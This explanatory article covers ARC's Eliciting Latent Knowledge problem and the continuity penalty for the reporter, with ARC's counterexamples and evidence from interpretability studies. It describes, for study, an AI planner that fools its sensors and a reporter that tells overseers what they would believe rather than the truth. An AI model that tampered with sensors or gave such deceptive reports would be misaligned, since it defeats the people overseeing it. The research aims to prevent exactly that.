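# Requiring the Reporter to Be Continuous: A Strategy for Eliciting Latent Knowledge

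## The problem: two reporters that training cannot tell apart

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem of how to train an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its human overseers cannot see for themselves. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, set out the problem at the end of 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report also works through a series of possible solutions and describes a way each could fail.

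ARC then ran a contest for better ideas, and one of the winning entries proposed a continuity requirement for the reporter, ARC's name for the part of the system that answers questions. Training would penalize the reporter whenever its answers change sharply while the world barely changes.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but coordinating the actuators is too complicated for them, so they use an AI system. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge some of the forecast videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast the second model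 rates highest.

The search therefore selects for good video. A plan that keeps the diamond safe produces good video, but so does one that lets a thief steal it and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. When a plan is long and intricate, nobody can tell which kind it is by reading it. More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues think adding sensors is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because a capable enough planner might get around any set of sensors, leaving the owners in an arms race with their own security system.

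They hope to use what the predictor already knows. If it correctly forecasts the footage that follows tampering, then its latent state, the internal activations that encode its picture of what is happening, must contain information about the tampering. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the theft. Some experiments suggest that networks hold such information. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models for stronger oversight, cites work by Burns and colleagues that recovered truth-related information from a language model's activations without supervising those internal states directly. That work did not cover video predictors, and finding information inside a network falls well short of getting the network to report it.

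The reporter is meant to close that gap. It is a second output, attached to the predictor, that reads the latent state and answers questions in ordinary language. The owners could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject every plan for which the answer is no, without needing to understand how the theft worked.

### Two ways to get the same marks

Training a reporter requires correct answers, so ARC's baseline strategy uses only situations in which people are confident of what happened. For instance, a weak AI might run the vault, so that its plans are easy to follow and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

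To show how this can go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Given the values of the observed variables, the net gives probabilities for the rest. The two nets may contain different variables. The human's might include "where the diamond is", with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have one variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

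ARC wants a reporter that is a direct translator, which goes through the predictor's points, finds the diamond, and works out which of the human's categories its location falls under. ARC fears getting a human simulator, which takes only the forecast video and the action sequence from the predictor, runs the human's own inference on them, and gives the answer a human would reach after watching. The two compare as follows when asked whether the diamond is still in the room.

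| What happens | What a viewer concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator | Usable for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | It is there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft in full view | It is gone | No | No | Yes |
| A theft behind a flawless fake image | It is there | No | Yes | No, since nobody could label it correctly |

Training lowers a loss, which measures how far the reporter's answers are from the human labels. The two reporters give the same answers on the usable rows, so they have the same loss, and training on the labels does not favor either one. Their answers differ only on the flawless fake, which is the case the owners built the reporter for.

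Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. If a thief fools a labeler, the label records the labeler's false belief. Training then penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly, but not the human simulator, which reproduces the false belief.

An obvious response is to collect better data. ARC considered having one person operate the vault and try to fool another, with the operator supplying the labels. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera, and the operator exploits number 9 while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates an ideally thorough human, who checks all hundred, gets it right. That second reporter still fails when the vault's AI exploits a physical effect that no human knows about. Labelers with AI assistants could detect more kinds of tampering,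 but not all of them, so "human" in "human simulator" is best read as the best-informed overseers that the training budget can buy.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about this problem. It models an evaluator who marks an AI's answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, then every AI that performs optimally in training gives the evaluator's answer when that differs from the AI's own best guess. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, a training strategy that does not favor one equally capable system over another may still produce the imitator. In the paper's example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict what the engineer would say,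 and the difference appears only with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch.

The result for flawless labels establishes a possibility but does not estimate its probability. It also assumes that people and AI describe the world with the same variables, so it does not address the mismatch between Bayes nets that ARC considers central. The important condition here is that training does not favor any system over others that behave equally well. The theorem therefore does not cover a strategy that chooses among such systems based on what happens inside them.

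### Breaking the tie

ARC's way of introducing such a preference is a regularizer, a term added to the training loss to favor one kind of model among those that fit the data equally well:

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × regularizer

The question-answering loss depends only on the reporter's answers, while the regularizer can depend on how the reporter arrives at them. For example, it can penalize the size of the reporter's parameters or, to encourage continuity, how sharply its answers change between nearby latent states. The weight λ sets the strength of the regularizer and is 0.1 in ARC's schematic code.

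Suppose both reporters answer every training question correctly, so each has a question-answering loss of 0, and the regularizer is 2 for the direct translator and 3 for the human simulator. With λ at 0.1, the total losses are 0.2 and 0.3, so the direct translator has the lower loss. Halving λ gives 0.1 and 0.15, which leaves the order unchanged. When both reporters fit the data perfectly, any positive λ favors the one with the lower regularizer value, so tuning λ cannot fix a regularizer that ranks the two in the wrong order.

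The size of λ matters once the labels contain errors. Suppose one label in a hundred is wrong and each wrong label adds 1 to the direct translator's loss, or 0.01 on average. With λ at 0.1, the direct translator still has the lower total loss, 0.21 against 0.30 for the other reporter. If λ is only 0.005, its total is higher, at 0.020 against 0.015. The direct translator keeps its advantage as long as the average loss from the errors is smaller than λ times the gap between the two penalties. Christiano and colleagues rely on a margin of this kind when they set labeling errors aside, arguing that a method that favors honesty on perfect data should tolerate at least a few mistakes.

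Making λ very large would not work either, because a reporter that says "yes" to everything might incur no penalty. If it were wrong on 40 percent of the questions, its total would be 0.4 for any λ, which is already lower than the direct translator's total of 0.61 at λ = 0.3.

### The builder and the breaker

A proposed regularizer therefore works only if it penalizes the human simulator more than the direct translator. ARC tests this on paper, with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a way the world could be, including how the predictor works inside and how people answer questions. The builder says which reporter should emerge in that world, and the breaker looks for a dishonest one that training might produce instead. The builder may object that the scenario is inconsistent or implausible once someone fills in the details.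 If the objection fails, the breaker has a counterexample and the builder must start again. The baseline strategy, the two Bayes nets, the direct translator and the human simulator make up one complete round of this game.

A single counterexample defeats a strategy, however unlikely the case. ARC argues that a predictor could reason with one tidy Bayes net without contradicting logic or physics, and that an honest reporter has no obvious reason to fail if it does. ARC does not believe that real networks reason this way. The failure must still be clear-cut, meaning that the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing the right one, as when it reports that a stolen diamond is safe. ARC excludes cases such as someone replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, because they raise a puzzle about what counts as the same diamond.

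Christiano had already described this standard in *My research methodology*. He looks for algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. The standard is this high because a method that works on today's systems may stop working soon after AI systems learn to outsmart people, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Testing strategies on paper is also quick, so researchers can discard many in the time it would take to implement one.

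The method does not show how often a strategy would fail in practice. A strategy that ARC has broken might work on nearly every network anyone ever trains. Christiano and colleagues accept this limitation, and expect even some of their simplest proposals to play a part in practical attempts. They were also unsure whether a worst-case solution exists, and Christiano put the chance at perhaps 50 percent.

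A solution must also be competitive, or somebody will deploy a system without it. ARC compares each proposal with the "unaligned benchmark", the system developers would have built if they had not cared about honest answers. The honest version must take a similar amount of computation to train, run about as fast, and do its original job about as well when nobody is asking it questions.

This requirement rules out some attractive ideas. AI assistants might be able to teach the overseers everything the predictor has learned, but training them could take far more computation than training the predictor, which ARC counts as a failure. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts could make its predictions worse. A penalty on the reporter would add less computation. If training the reporter took a tenth as much computation as training the predictor (again an invented figure), doubling that amount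 would raise the total by about 9 percent.

### What a prize meant

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to outsiders. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. A proposal could win a prize without solving ELK, as long as the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it.

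That was still demanding, because the existing counterexamples required entrants to suppose that translating between the predictor's concepts and human ones could be arbitrarily complex, while simulating a human took little computation. Entrants also had to allow for tampering so complete that no later action would reveal it. ARC advised them to "open up the black box" and penalize something about the model's structure, because it doubted that better data alone would be enough.

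The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* record 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No entry earned the $50,000 offered for the most promising new ideas. ARC acknowledged that the judging involved fuzzy calls and that its standards shifted somewhat between the two halves of the contest, so the distinction between a prize and an honorable mention deserves only moderate weight.

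A proposal could win a prize without working. ARC published the results sorted into families of strategies, each with a counterexample that ARC thought defeated it. Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to require the reporter to be continuous, though ARC had a counterexample to that too.

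## Why a smoothness penalty might favor the honest reporter

*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists $70,000 in awards from the first 30 proposals. The largest award, $20,000, went to Marks. The list does not describe the winning proposals, but when ARC later sorted the prizewinners by strategy, it listed Marks only under continuity and listed nobody else there. ARC explained the strategy in its own words, so its summary may differ in detail from what Marks submitted.

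### A screen that goes up faster each time

In ARC's example, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the room with the diamond still in it. If the screen goes up slowly, the camera records it and a viewer can tell something is wrong. If it goes up entirely between two frames, the video looks normal. ARC considers a series of attempts in which raising the screen takes 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, and supposes that the tenth attempt is the first in which the camera doesn't record the screen going up.

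The ninth attempt takes 1/256 of a second, about 3.9 milliseconds, and the tenth takes half that, about 1.95. Suppose the robber gets the diamond every time and the reporter gives a probability that the diamond is still in the room. (ARC gives no probabilities, so these are illustrative.) The direct translator might answer 0.020 for the ninth attempt and 0.021 for the tenth, since almost nothing about the theft has changed. The human simulator answers 0.02 for the ninth, because a viewer would notice the screen, and 0.98 for the tenth, because a viewer would not.

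The steepness of a function is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. Between these two attempts, the input changes by 1.95 milliseconds, so the human simulator has a steepness of 0.96 / 0.00195, or about 490 per second. The direct translator has a steepness of about 0.5 per second.

The argument doesn't require the robber to succeed on the tenth attempt in particular, which implies a camera that takes between 256 and 512 frames per second. At a more ordinary 30 frames per second, the gap between frames is 33.3 milliseconds, and a robber with good timing could succeed on the sixth attempt, which takes 31.25. The steepness between attempts five and six is only about 31 per second because those attempts are further apart in duration. Comparing a screen that takes 33.4 milliseconds with one that takes 33.3 gives 9,600 per second, and closer pairs on either side of the frame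 gap give still higher figures. If a function's steepness has an upper bound, that bound is called its Lipschitz constant, but a function that jumps has no such bound.

A real camera would soften the jump. Each frame gathers light for a short time, so a screen that arrives slightly late leaves a faint smear, and a viewer's confidence would fall over a narrow range of speeds instead of all at once. Standard neural networks also mostly compute continuous functions. So in practice, requiring a reporter to be continuous has to mean limiting its steepness, and the hope is that the human simulator is much steeper than the direct translator.

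### Working backward from the video

ARC attributes the flip to the direction of the human simulator's reasoning. The camera turns a state of the world into video. A viewer works backward from the video to the state that probably produced it, and the human simulator copies that inference. The inverse of a continuous function can be discontinuous, so even if small changes in the world cause only small changes in the video, a small change in the video may cause a large change in the inferred state.

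A standard example from mathematics wraps a line segment around a circle. Take the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and send each number t to the point reached by going that fraction of the way around a circle of radius 1:

f(t) = (cos 2πt, sin 2πt)

This function is continuous, and its steepness never exceeds 2π, about 6.3. Each point on the circle comes from exactly one number, so the function has an inverse. But the points for 0.001 and 0.999 lie on either side of the starting point, about 0.0126 apart, and the inverse sends them to numbers 0.998 apart, so its steepness there is about 79. For 0.0001 and 0.9999, the inverse's steepness is about 796, and it keeps growing as the points get closer together.

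The vault's camera is harder to invert than the circle because two different worlds can produce exactly the same video, so the viewer has to pick the more plausible one. Suppose a viewer initially thinks there is a 2 percent chance that someone has stolen the diamond behind a screen. A normal-looking video fits a perfectly hidden theft as well as it fits an untouched room, so the viewer's probability that the diamond is there stays at 0.98. If one added frame shows the edge of a screen, and such a frame is 2,400 times as likely if there was a theft, the odds go from 49 to 1 in favor of the diamond's being there to about 49 to 1 against, and the probability drops to 0.02. The viewer is reasoning correctly in both cases. The answer changes steeply because it depends on a small piece of evidence that the robber can remove by moving slightly faster.

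The direct translator skips this inference, because it reads the diamond's location from the predictor's latent state.

### Turning the intuition into a penalty

Christiano and colleagues had already considered comparing neighboring cases. They imagined a person looking at two worlds with nearly identical actions and video, where the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering in that one and not in the other, it may be a human simulator. Their version relies on a person to notice the discrepancy. A continuity penalty makes the comparison automatically, and it uses the predictor's latent states to decide which worlds are neighbors:

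1. Run the predictor on many situations and record its latent state for each.
2. Pick pairs of situations whose latent states are close together.
3. Ask the reporter the same question about both members of a pair.
4. Charge the reporter for the difference between its answers.

In Christiano and colleagues' schematic code the latent state is a list of numbers, so the distance between two latent states is easy to compute. ARC describes the penalty in words and leaves the formula open. One way to write it, with r(q, z) for the reporter's answer to question q given latent state z, is

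continuity penalty = average of |r(q, z) − r(q, z′)| / ‖z − z′‖

where the average runs over the chosen questions and pairs of latent states, and ‖z − z′‖ is the distance between the two states. This is the reporter's average steepness, and it takes the place of the regularizer in the total loss, with λ as its weight. The distance between latent states stands in for the distance between worlds, a substitution that ARC's counterexample attacks.

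Two situations drawn at random will rarely have close latent states. To find pairs that do, a trainer could search a large collection for near neighbors, or slightly alter a sequence of actions and keep the pair if the latent states turn out to be close. Adding a little random noise to a latent state would take less computation, but the result might be a state that the predictor never produces, and then the question has no clear right answer.

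The choice matters because the two reporters are equally steep on most pairs. Suppose the latent states in every pair are 0.1 apart and the direct translator's answers always differ by 0.01, for a steepness of 0.1. The human simulator's answers also differ by 0.01, except when a viewer would detect the theft in one member of the pair and miss it in the other. On those mixed pairs they differ by 0.96, for a steepness of 9.6. The table compares the average steepness with two other possible penalties, using invented proportions of mixed pairs.

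| Penalty | Direct translator | Human simulator, 10 mixed pairs in 1,000 | Human simulator, 1 mixed pair in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steepness | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.11 |
| Average squared steepness | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Largest steepness | 0.10 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

With one mixed pair in a thousand and λ at 0.1, penalizing the average steepness gives the direct translator an advantage of only about 0.001 in total loss. Labeling errors that add more than that to its average loss would cancel the advantage. Squaring each pair's steepness before averaging makes the advantage about ten times as large. Penalizing the largest steepness instead makes it larger still, but then a single pair on which the honest answer really jumps could outweigh everything else.

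The penalty needs no human labels, because it depends only on two latent states and the reporter's answers about them. Training can therefore include diamond thefts that no overseer could detect, which the question-answering loss has to leave out. This is the main attraction of the strategy, since the two reporters disagree only on such cases.

On its own, the penalty would favor a reporter that always gives the same answer, because its steepness is zero. The question-answering loss rules that reporter out as long as λ is not too large, because people can label some rooms where the diamond is present and others where it is gone.

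### Questions with continuous answers

The honest answer to a yes-or-no question can also jump. The direct translator's answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" changes from yes to no if a robber drops the diamond one centimeter outside the doorway instead of one centimeter inside. The penalty counts this jump against the direct translator, just as it counts missing the screen against the human simulator.

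For this reason ARC suggests measuring the difference in answers on questions where people expect the true answer to vary continuously with the state of the world, such as questions about the positions and orientations of objects. If the question is how far the diamond is from the pedestal, the direct translator's answers for the two drops differ by two centimeters. The human simulator's answer still jumps when the screen is no longer visible to the camera. A viewer who notices the screen on the ninth attempt might guess that the diamond is already ten meters away, but on the tenth the same viewer would think it is on the pedestal.

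The smoothness penalty also depends on the form of the answer. When an object turns from 359 degrees to 1 degree, it moves only 2 degrees, but the number describing its orientation changes by 358. As in the circle example, an honest reporter would be penalized needlessly. Reporting the orientation as the two coordinates of a point on a circle avoids the jump.

People still have to choose the questions, but they do so once for each type of question instead of once for every case. If the reporter gave the diamond's position honestly, the owners could also work out whether it is in the room. Some questions, such as whether someone has copied a password, have no obvious continuous version. For these, Christiano and colleagues mention that if one specialized reporter were trustworthy, developers might be able to train a general reporter to agree with it. That would constrain the general reporter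 only on questions that both reporters answer.

### How far honesty can spread

In the screen example, the penalty extends an honest answer from a theft that people can label to one that they cannot. This works less well the farther apart they are. If a reporter's steepness never exceeds L, its answers at two latent states a distance D apart can differ by at most L × D. Suppose L is 1, neighboring attempts are 0.1 apart, and training on labels has fixed the answer for the ninth attempt at 0.02. The answer for the tenth, which nobody labeled, can then be at most 0.12. The limit is 0.22 for the eleventh and 0.52 after five steps, so by then the reporter could say that the diamond is probably there.

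ARC's series is a favorable case because the steps get smaller. If latent distance corresponded to the difference in the time taken to raise the screen, every attempt after the ninth would lie within 3.9 milliseconds of the ninth, however fast the screen became. A reporter with a steepness below 120 per second would have to give all those later attempts a probability under one half.

A penalty is weaker than a strict limit because a reporter can still exceed any given steepness by incurring a larger penalty. A reporter can also reduce some penalties by changing its answer gradually. Suppose a long chain of equally spaced latent states starts at a visible theft and ends at a hidden one. One reporter goes from 0.02 to 0.98 in a single step, and another makes the same change in 96 steps of 0.01. A penalty on the size of each change is 0.96 in total for both. A penalty on the square of each change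 is about 0.92 for the sudden reporter and 0.01 for the gradual one. Squaring therefore works well against a human simulator that flips abruptly but does little to stop a reporter that moves slowly from the truth to the viewer's belief.

Some kinds of tampering may have no chain of intermediate cases leading to them. A thief might switch the camera to a recorded feed by changing one line of software, and there may be no slower or clumsier version of this theft that gradually turns into the perfect one. If the latent states for such thefts form a group far from any case that people can label, a reporter could wrongly call the diamond safe throughout the group without increasing its smoothness penalty.

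Time might supply a chain in such cases, because every act of tampering has a moment before it. ARC credits "Taylor et al." with a similar intuition and describes their work as proposing a measure of distance between worlds by which worlds change slowly over time. This description matches a passage in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The passage is about how to build a system that puts a sandwich in a room instead of fooling the sensors that check for one.

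Taylor and colleagues suggest describing each state of the world by a short list of features that make future observations easy to predict, then scoring the state by how close its features are to those of a state that certainly contains a sandwich. This separates a real sandwich from a printed picture of one, since moving the camera would expose the paper, but not from a "delusion box", a virtual world that the system plugs into its own sensors. The delusion box produces the same observations as a real sandwich would, whatever the system does next.

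The proposed remedy is to look at the moment just before the system enters the virtual world. At that point it could still back out and see the empty table, so its features should be far from those of the sandwich state. If the features cannot make large jumps, they must still be far away just after the system enters. To use invented numbers, if the earlier state is 10 units from the sandwich state and features can move at most 1 unit per time step, the first state inside the virtual world is at least 9 units away. After ten steps, continuity no longer guarantees any distance, for the same reason that the guarantee weakens along a chain of robberies.

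This proposal restricts the features that describe the world, whereas the continuity penalty restricts a reporter's answers. It also links successive moments in one history, while ARC's example compares alternative versions of a theft. Taylor and colleagues thought the approach worth exploring but said it needed more work to formalize and test. Christiano and colleagues sympathized with the intuition but had not managed to turn it into a promising approach to ELK.

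## ARC's counterexample: nearby internal states can mean very different worlds

ARC's counterexample to the continuity penalty is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its text but reverses its meaning, so two close latent states can describe very different worlds.

### A predictor that works in sentences

Suppose the latent state encodes a list of 200 statements, one of which is either "the diamond is on the pedestal" or "the diamond is not on the pedestal". Two latent states that differ only in the word "not" are close under any simple measure of distance, even though one describes a world where the diamond is safe and the other a world where a thief has it.

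An honest reporter has to give opposite answers for the two states, so the direct translator incurs a large penalty. The human simulator's penalty depends on the forecast video. If the list also includes the statement that a screen in front of the camera is playing film of the untouched room, both videos show the diamond. A viewer would reach the same conclusion from each, so the human simulator gives the same answer for both states and incurs no penalty.

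Asking for the diamond's position instead of a yes or no does not help. The true position varies smoothly with the state of the world, but the world may not vary smoothly with the latent state the reporter reads. Write w(z) for the world that latent state z describes and a(w) for the true answer in that world. The direct translator computes a(w(z)), which can be as steep as the steepness of a times that of w. Choosing the right questions limits the steepness of a but does not affect w. If adding "not" puts the diamond in a thief's pack ten meters away, the honest answer also moves ten meters.

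In a hypothetical example of how the totals might come out, a trainer collects 1,000 equally close pairs of latent states and asks a yes-or-no question about each. In 100 pairs, a negation reverses the true answer without changing the video. In another 5, the true answer stays the same, but a viewer would notice the tampering in one state but not the other, as with the ninth and tenth robberies. Each reversed answer counts as 1.

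| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Direct translator's reversals | Human simulator's reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden negation | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Viewer's detection threshold | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 895 | 0 | 0 |
| Average penalty per pair | | 0.1 | 0.005 |

If both reporters fit the labels perfectly, training favors the human simulator whatever the value of λ. Squaring the changes has no effect, since every change is 0 or 1, and penalizing only the largest change gives a tie. Training would favor the direct translator only if hidden negations were rarer than threshold pairs, which here means fewer than 5 in 1,000. Pairs on which the truth and the viewer's belief both reverse would add equally to both penalties, so they would not affect the comparison.

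A trainer could count adding "not" as a large change if the predictor used English, but its statements could be in a notation that nobody can read. Other small edits, such as changing one digit of a location, can matter just as much. To know which edits are important, the trainer would need to know what the statements mean, which is what the reporter was supposed to find out.

### Asking for a smoother representation

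Another fix is to train the predictor itself to use what ARC calls a "more continuous" representation. Training could require the forecast video to change only slightly between nearby latent states, or require nearby states to stay close together over time.

The requirement on video does not separate the hidden negations, because the two videos in each pair are the same. It would help if the theft eventually had a visible effect, but entrants could not count on that.

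ARC replies that a suitable representation may not exist in general. One reason to doubt that it does, though not one that ARC gives, is that a network may not have enough room to keep different combinations of facts far apart. Suppose it has to store 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts in 64 numbers. Keeping all 2^1000 combinations at least 1 unit apart would take a ball with a radius of more than 25,000 units. In a smaller ball, some combinations must be closer together than that, and they may differ in important facts.

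A different problem, which ARC considers more straightforward, is that the properties a trainer would use to enforce continuity can themselves change abruptly as the world varies. In ARC's example, a ball's position a few seconds later changes abruptly as its initial momentum changes gradually.

To put numbers on this, suppose the ball slides without friction toward a smooth ridge 0.2 meters high. To reach the top it needs a speed of

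√(2 × 9.81 × 0.2) ≈ 1.981 meters per second

At a launch speed of 1.97 meters per second, the ball stops about 2 millimeters below the top and slides back. At 1.99, it crosses the top at 0.19 meters per second and continues down the other side. Once both balls are on level ground again, they move apart at almost 4 meters per second, so two seconds later they are at least 7.9 meters apart. Their launch speeds differed by only 0.02 meters per second, which gives a steepness of at least 395 meters for each meter per second.

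A latent state that simply recorded the ball's position and speed would be very orderly, but it would fail a test of whether nearby states stay close over time. To pass, the predictor would have to place the two launches far apart from the start, while the worlds are still nearly identical, and do the same at the critical speed for every other ridge. The distance between latent states would then depend on how differently events turn out later, which could undo the original argument for the penalty. If a guard responds to the ninth robbery but not to the tenth, their futures diverge, and a predictor trained this way might no longer place the two robberies close together. The human simulator would then incur little penalty for suddenly changing its answer.

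Strictly speaking, the ball's position at any fixed time is a continuous function of its launch speed. Balls launched at almost exactly the critical speed linger near the top, and at a given moment they could be anywhere between the two outcomes. But only a tiny range of speeds produces this. On a one-meter-wide ridge shaped like a cosine wave, the gap between two balls near the top grows about 500-fold every second. Camera blur also softens the human simulator's jump. The dispute is therefore about which reporter is steeper, and on how many of the pairs that the trainer uses. ARC's own objection is that the repairs do not seem to work "when evaluated quantitatively".

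The ball can also make the honest answer change sharply with a small change in speed while the viewer's answer stays the same. Suppose it rolls behind the robber's screen, and crossing the ridge trips a switch that drops the diamond through the floor. The diamond stays if the ball rolls at 1.97 meters per second and is gone if it rolls at 1.99, but the video is the same in both cases.

The repair could also make the method uncompetitive, since it changes how developers train the predictor and might worsen its forecasts.

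ARC reported that it had neither seen nor found a definition of continuity that avoids these problems, or even one under which the direct translator is "more continuous" than the human simulator. A small group's unsuccessful search in early 2022 does not prove that no such definition exists.

### Does continuity assume too much?

throwaway8238, a pseudonymous entrant in the contest, made a more general objection while discussing the results online: any notion of continuity requires "asserting a structure onto the reporter". The commenter had reduced ELK to an AI with two true-or-false inputs. One records whether a diamond appears to be present, which people can observe, and the other is a secret, whether the diamond is a fake. People know nothing about how the AI works inside.

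In this tiny model, a continuity penalty favors the wrong reporter. There are three possible states: a real diamond, a fake one and no diamond. An honest reporter answers yes, no and no, while a reporter that imitates people answers yes, yes and no. Changing a single input can take the model from the real diamond to either of the other states. The honest reporter's answer flips in both cases, while the imitator's flips only when there is no diamond. The secret input plays the same role as "not" in ARC's counterexample.

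throwaway8238 liked continuity as a direction for research, provided that researchers gave up the requirement that the AI's inner workings be unknown. The commenter thought ELK impossible for an arbitrary AI but possibly solvable for one built with a particular technique on particular hardware. ARC's version of the problem is less restrictive, since it lets the trainer inspect the predictor's activations. Even so, treating distance between activations as distance between worlds is an assumption about structure, and being able to read the activations does not make it true.

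### Distances inside trained networks

Researchers can measure whether the assumption holds for a particular kind of network. Some of the most favorable evidence comes from Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They proposed that the possible values of a concept, such as a date or a color, correspond continuously and one-to-one to directions in a model's activations. In one test on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, they isolated the part of the activations that represents the year and found that the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

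Recent years were more spread out along the curve, so distances along it did not match differences in years. They matched a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, so an honest reporter asked for the year would be about six times as steep at the start of the century as at the end. That unevenness is mild compared with a negation, and a continuity penalty could probably tolerate it.

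A video model gave a less encouraging result. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car has to build up momentum to escape from a valley. Given a frame and an action, the network predicts the next frame, as the SmartVault's predictor does on a much larger scale. It compresses each frame into 64 numbers, and as the car's position changes, these numbers trace a curve that folds back on itself. The states for the car at the wall (position −1.2) and at the goal (near 0.4) are neighbors, even though these positions are far apart on a track that runs from −1.2 to 0.6.

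Wurgaft and colleagues compared 50 positions along the track and found that differences in the model's output had a correlation of 0.99 with distance along the curve, but only 0.06 with straight-line distance. They calculated that output, a set of probabilities for the car's position, from the same activations, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than a correlation with an independent measurement would be. The fold in the curve does not depend on that calculation. Because of the fold, a penalty based on straight-line distance could pair a frame at the wall with one at the goal and count against an honest reporter for placing the car 1.6 units apart in the two.

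Measuring distance along the curve would fix this, but the researchers drew the curve by sorting frames by the car's true position, and nobody has the equivalent information for a theft that no one can detect. Modell and colleagues estimated distances without such labels by linking each state to its nearest neighbors and adding up the lengths of the links. They warn that a single mistaken link can cause enormous errors, and such a link would be likely where the curve folds back on itself.

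The evidence on negation comes from models that process text. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that, in a model that matches text with images, adding "not" to a concept moved its representation by 31 percent of the representation's length. If the length stays the same, that corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. The change is detectable, but the negated phrase stays close to the original. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) likewise notes that text encoders give high similarity to pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school".

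The shift may at least be predictable. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared questions with and without a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" In the middle layers of Google's language model Gemma 3 12B, negation moved the activations in much the same direction whatever the question was about, with an average cosine similarity of 0.853 between each shift and the mean shift. Subtracting the mean shift from the activations for a negated question restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases.

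A trainer could give such a direction extra weight when measuring distance, so that negated pairs would no longer count as close. But Yoon and colleagues analyzed only questions on which the model had handled the negation correctly. Across their full benchmark, the eight models they tested repeated the original answer in 37 to 71 percent of the cases where they had answered the plain question correctly. The experiments also put the negation in the model's input, whereas a video predictor's record that a diamond is missing need not resemble a word.

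Other experiments measure how a network's later layers respond to small changes in its activations. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and moved in 50 steps from the activations for one prompt to those for the other. In models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the typical output stayed nearly constant, changed sharply partway along, and then stayed nearly constant again. The change was sharper in larger models and after longer training.

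*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found similar regions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models' layers shrink small differences between activations within a region and amplify them at its border. Activations from two pieces of ordinary text usually had such a border between them, while artificial activations with similar statistics usually did not. The height of the border distinguished the two kinds of pairs with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

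These regions could help or hurt the continuity strategy. If each region corresponds to one state of affairs, the honest answer stays the same inside it and changes only at the border, where few real situations may lie. Since later layers stretch differences at the borders, a reporter that reads those layers might not need to change its answers as sharply as one that reads earlier layers. But at a sharp border, a small change in activations can greatly change the network's predictions, as in ARC's counterexample. Finlayson and colleagues expect more complicated behavior for very similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts, and a continuity penalty would rely on such pairs.

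None of these experiments trained a reporter. A more direct test would use a simulated vault, where the researchers know what really happened. They could count the pairs of nearby internal states where the truth changes unseen (100 in the invented case) and the pairs where only a viewer's belief changes (5 in that case). If changes of belief were far more common, developers would have a good reason to add the penalty when training a reporter for that predictor. ARC's worst-case counterexample would still stand, and the result might not carry over to a more capable predictor, which could model the world differently. ARC raises the same possibility against the strategy of training a sequence of reporters.

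## How the strategy compares with other penalties on the reporter

Each penalty proposed for ELK depends on some difference between the direct translator and the human simulator, and each of ARC's counterexamples describes a case where that difference disappears or reverses. The proposals most similar to the continuity penalty also compare cases that differ only slightly.

### Rewarding answers that vary

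Some entrants proposed almost the opposite of a continuity penalty, rewarding the reporter for being sensitive to changes in the predictor's latent state. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a safe diamond and a theft hidden by a hacked camera. Both produce the same video, and only the direct translator answers differently in the two cases.

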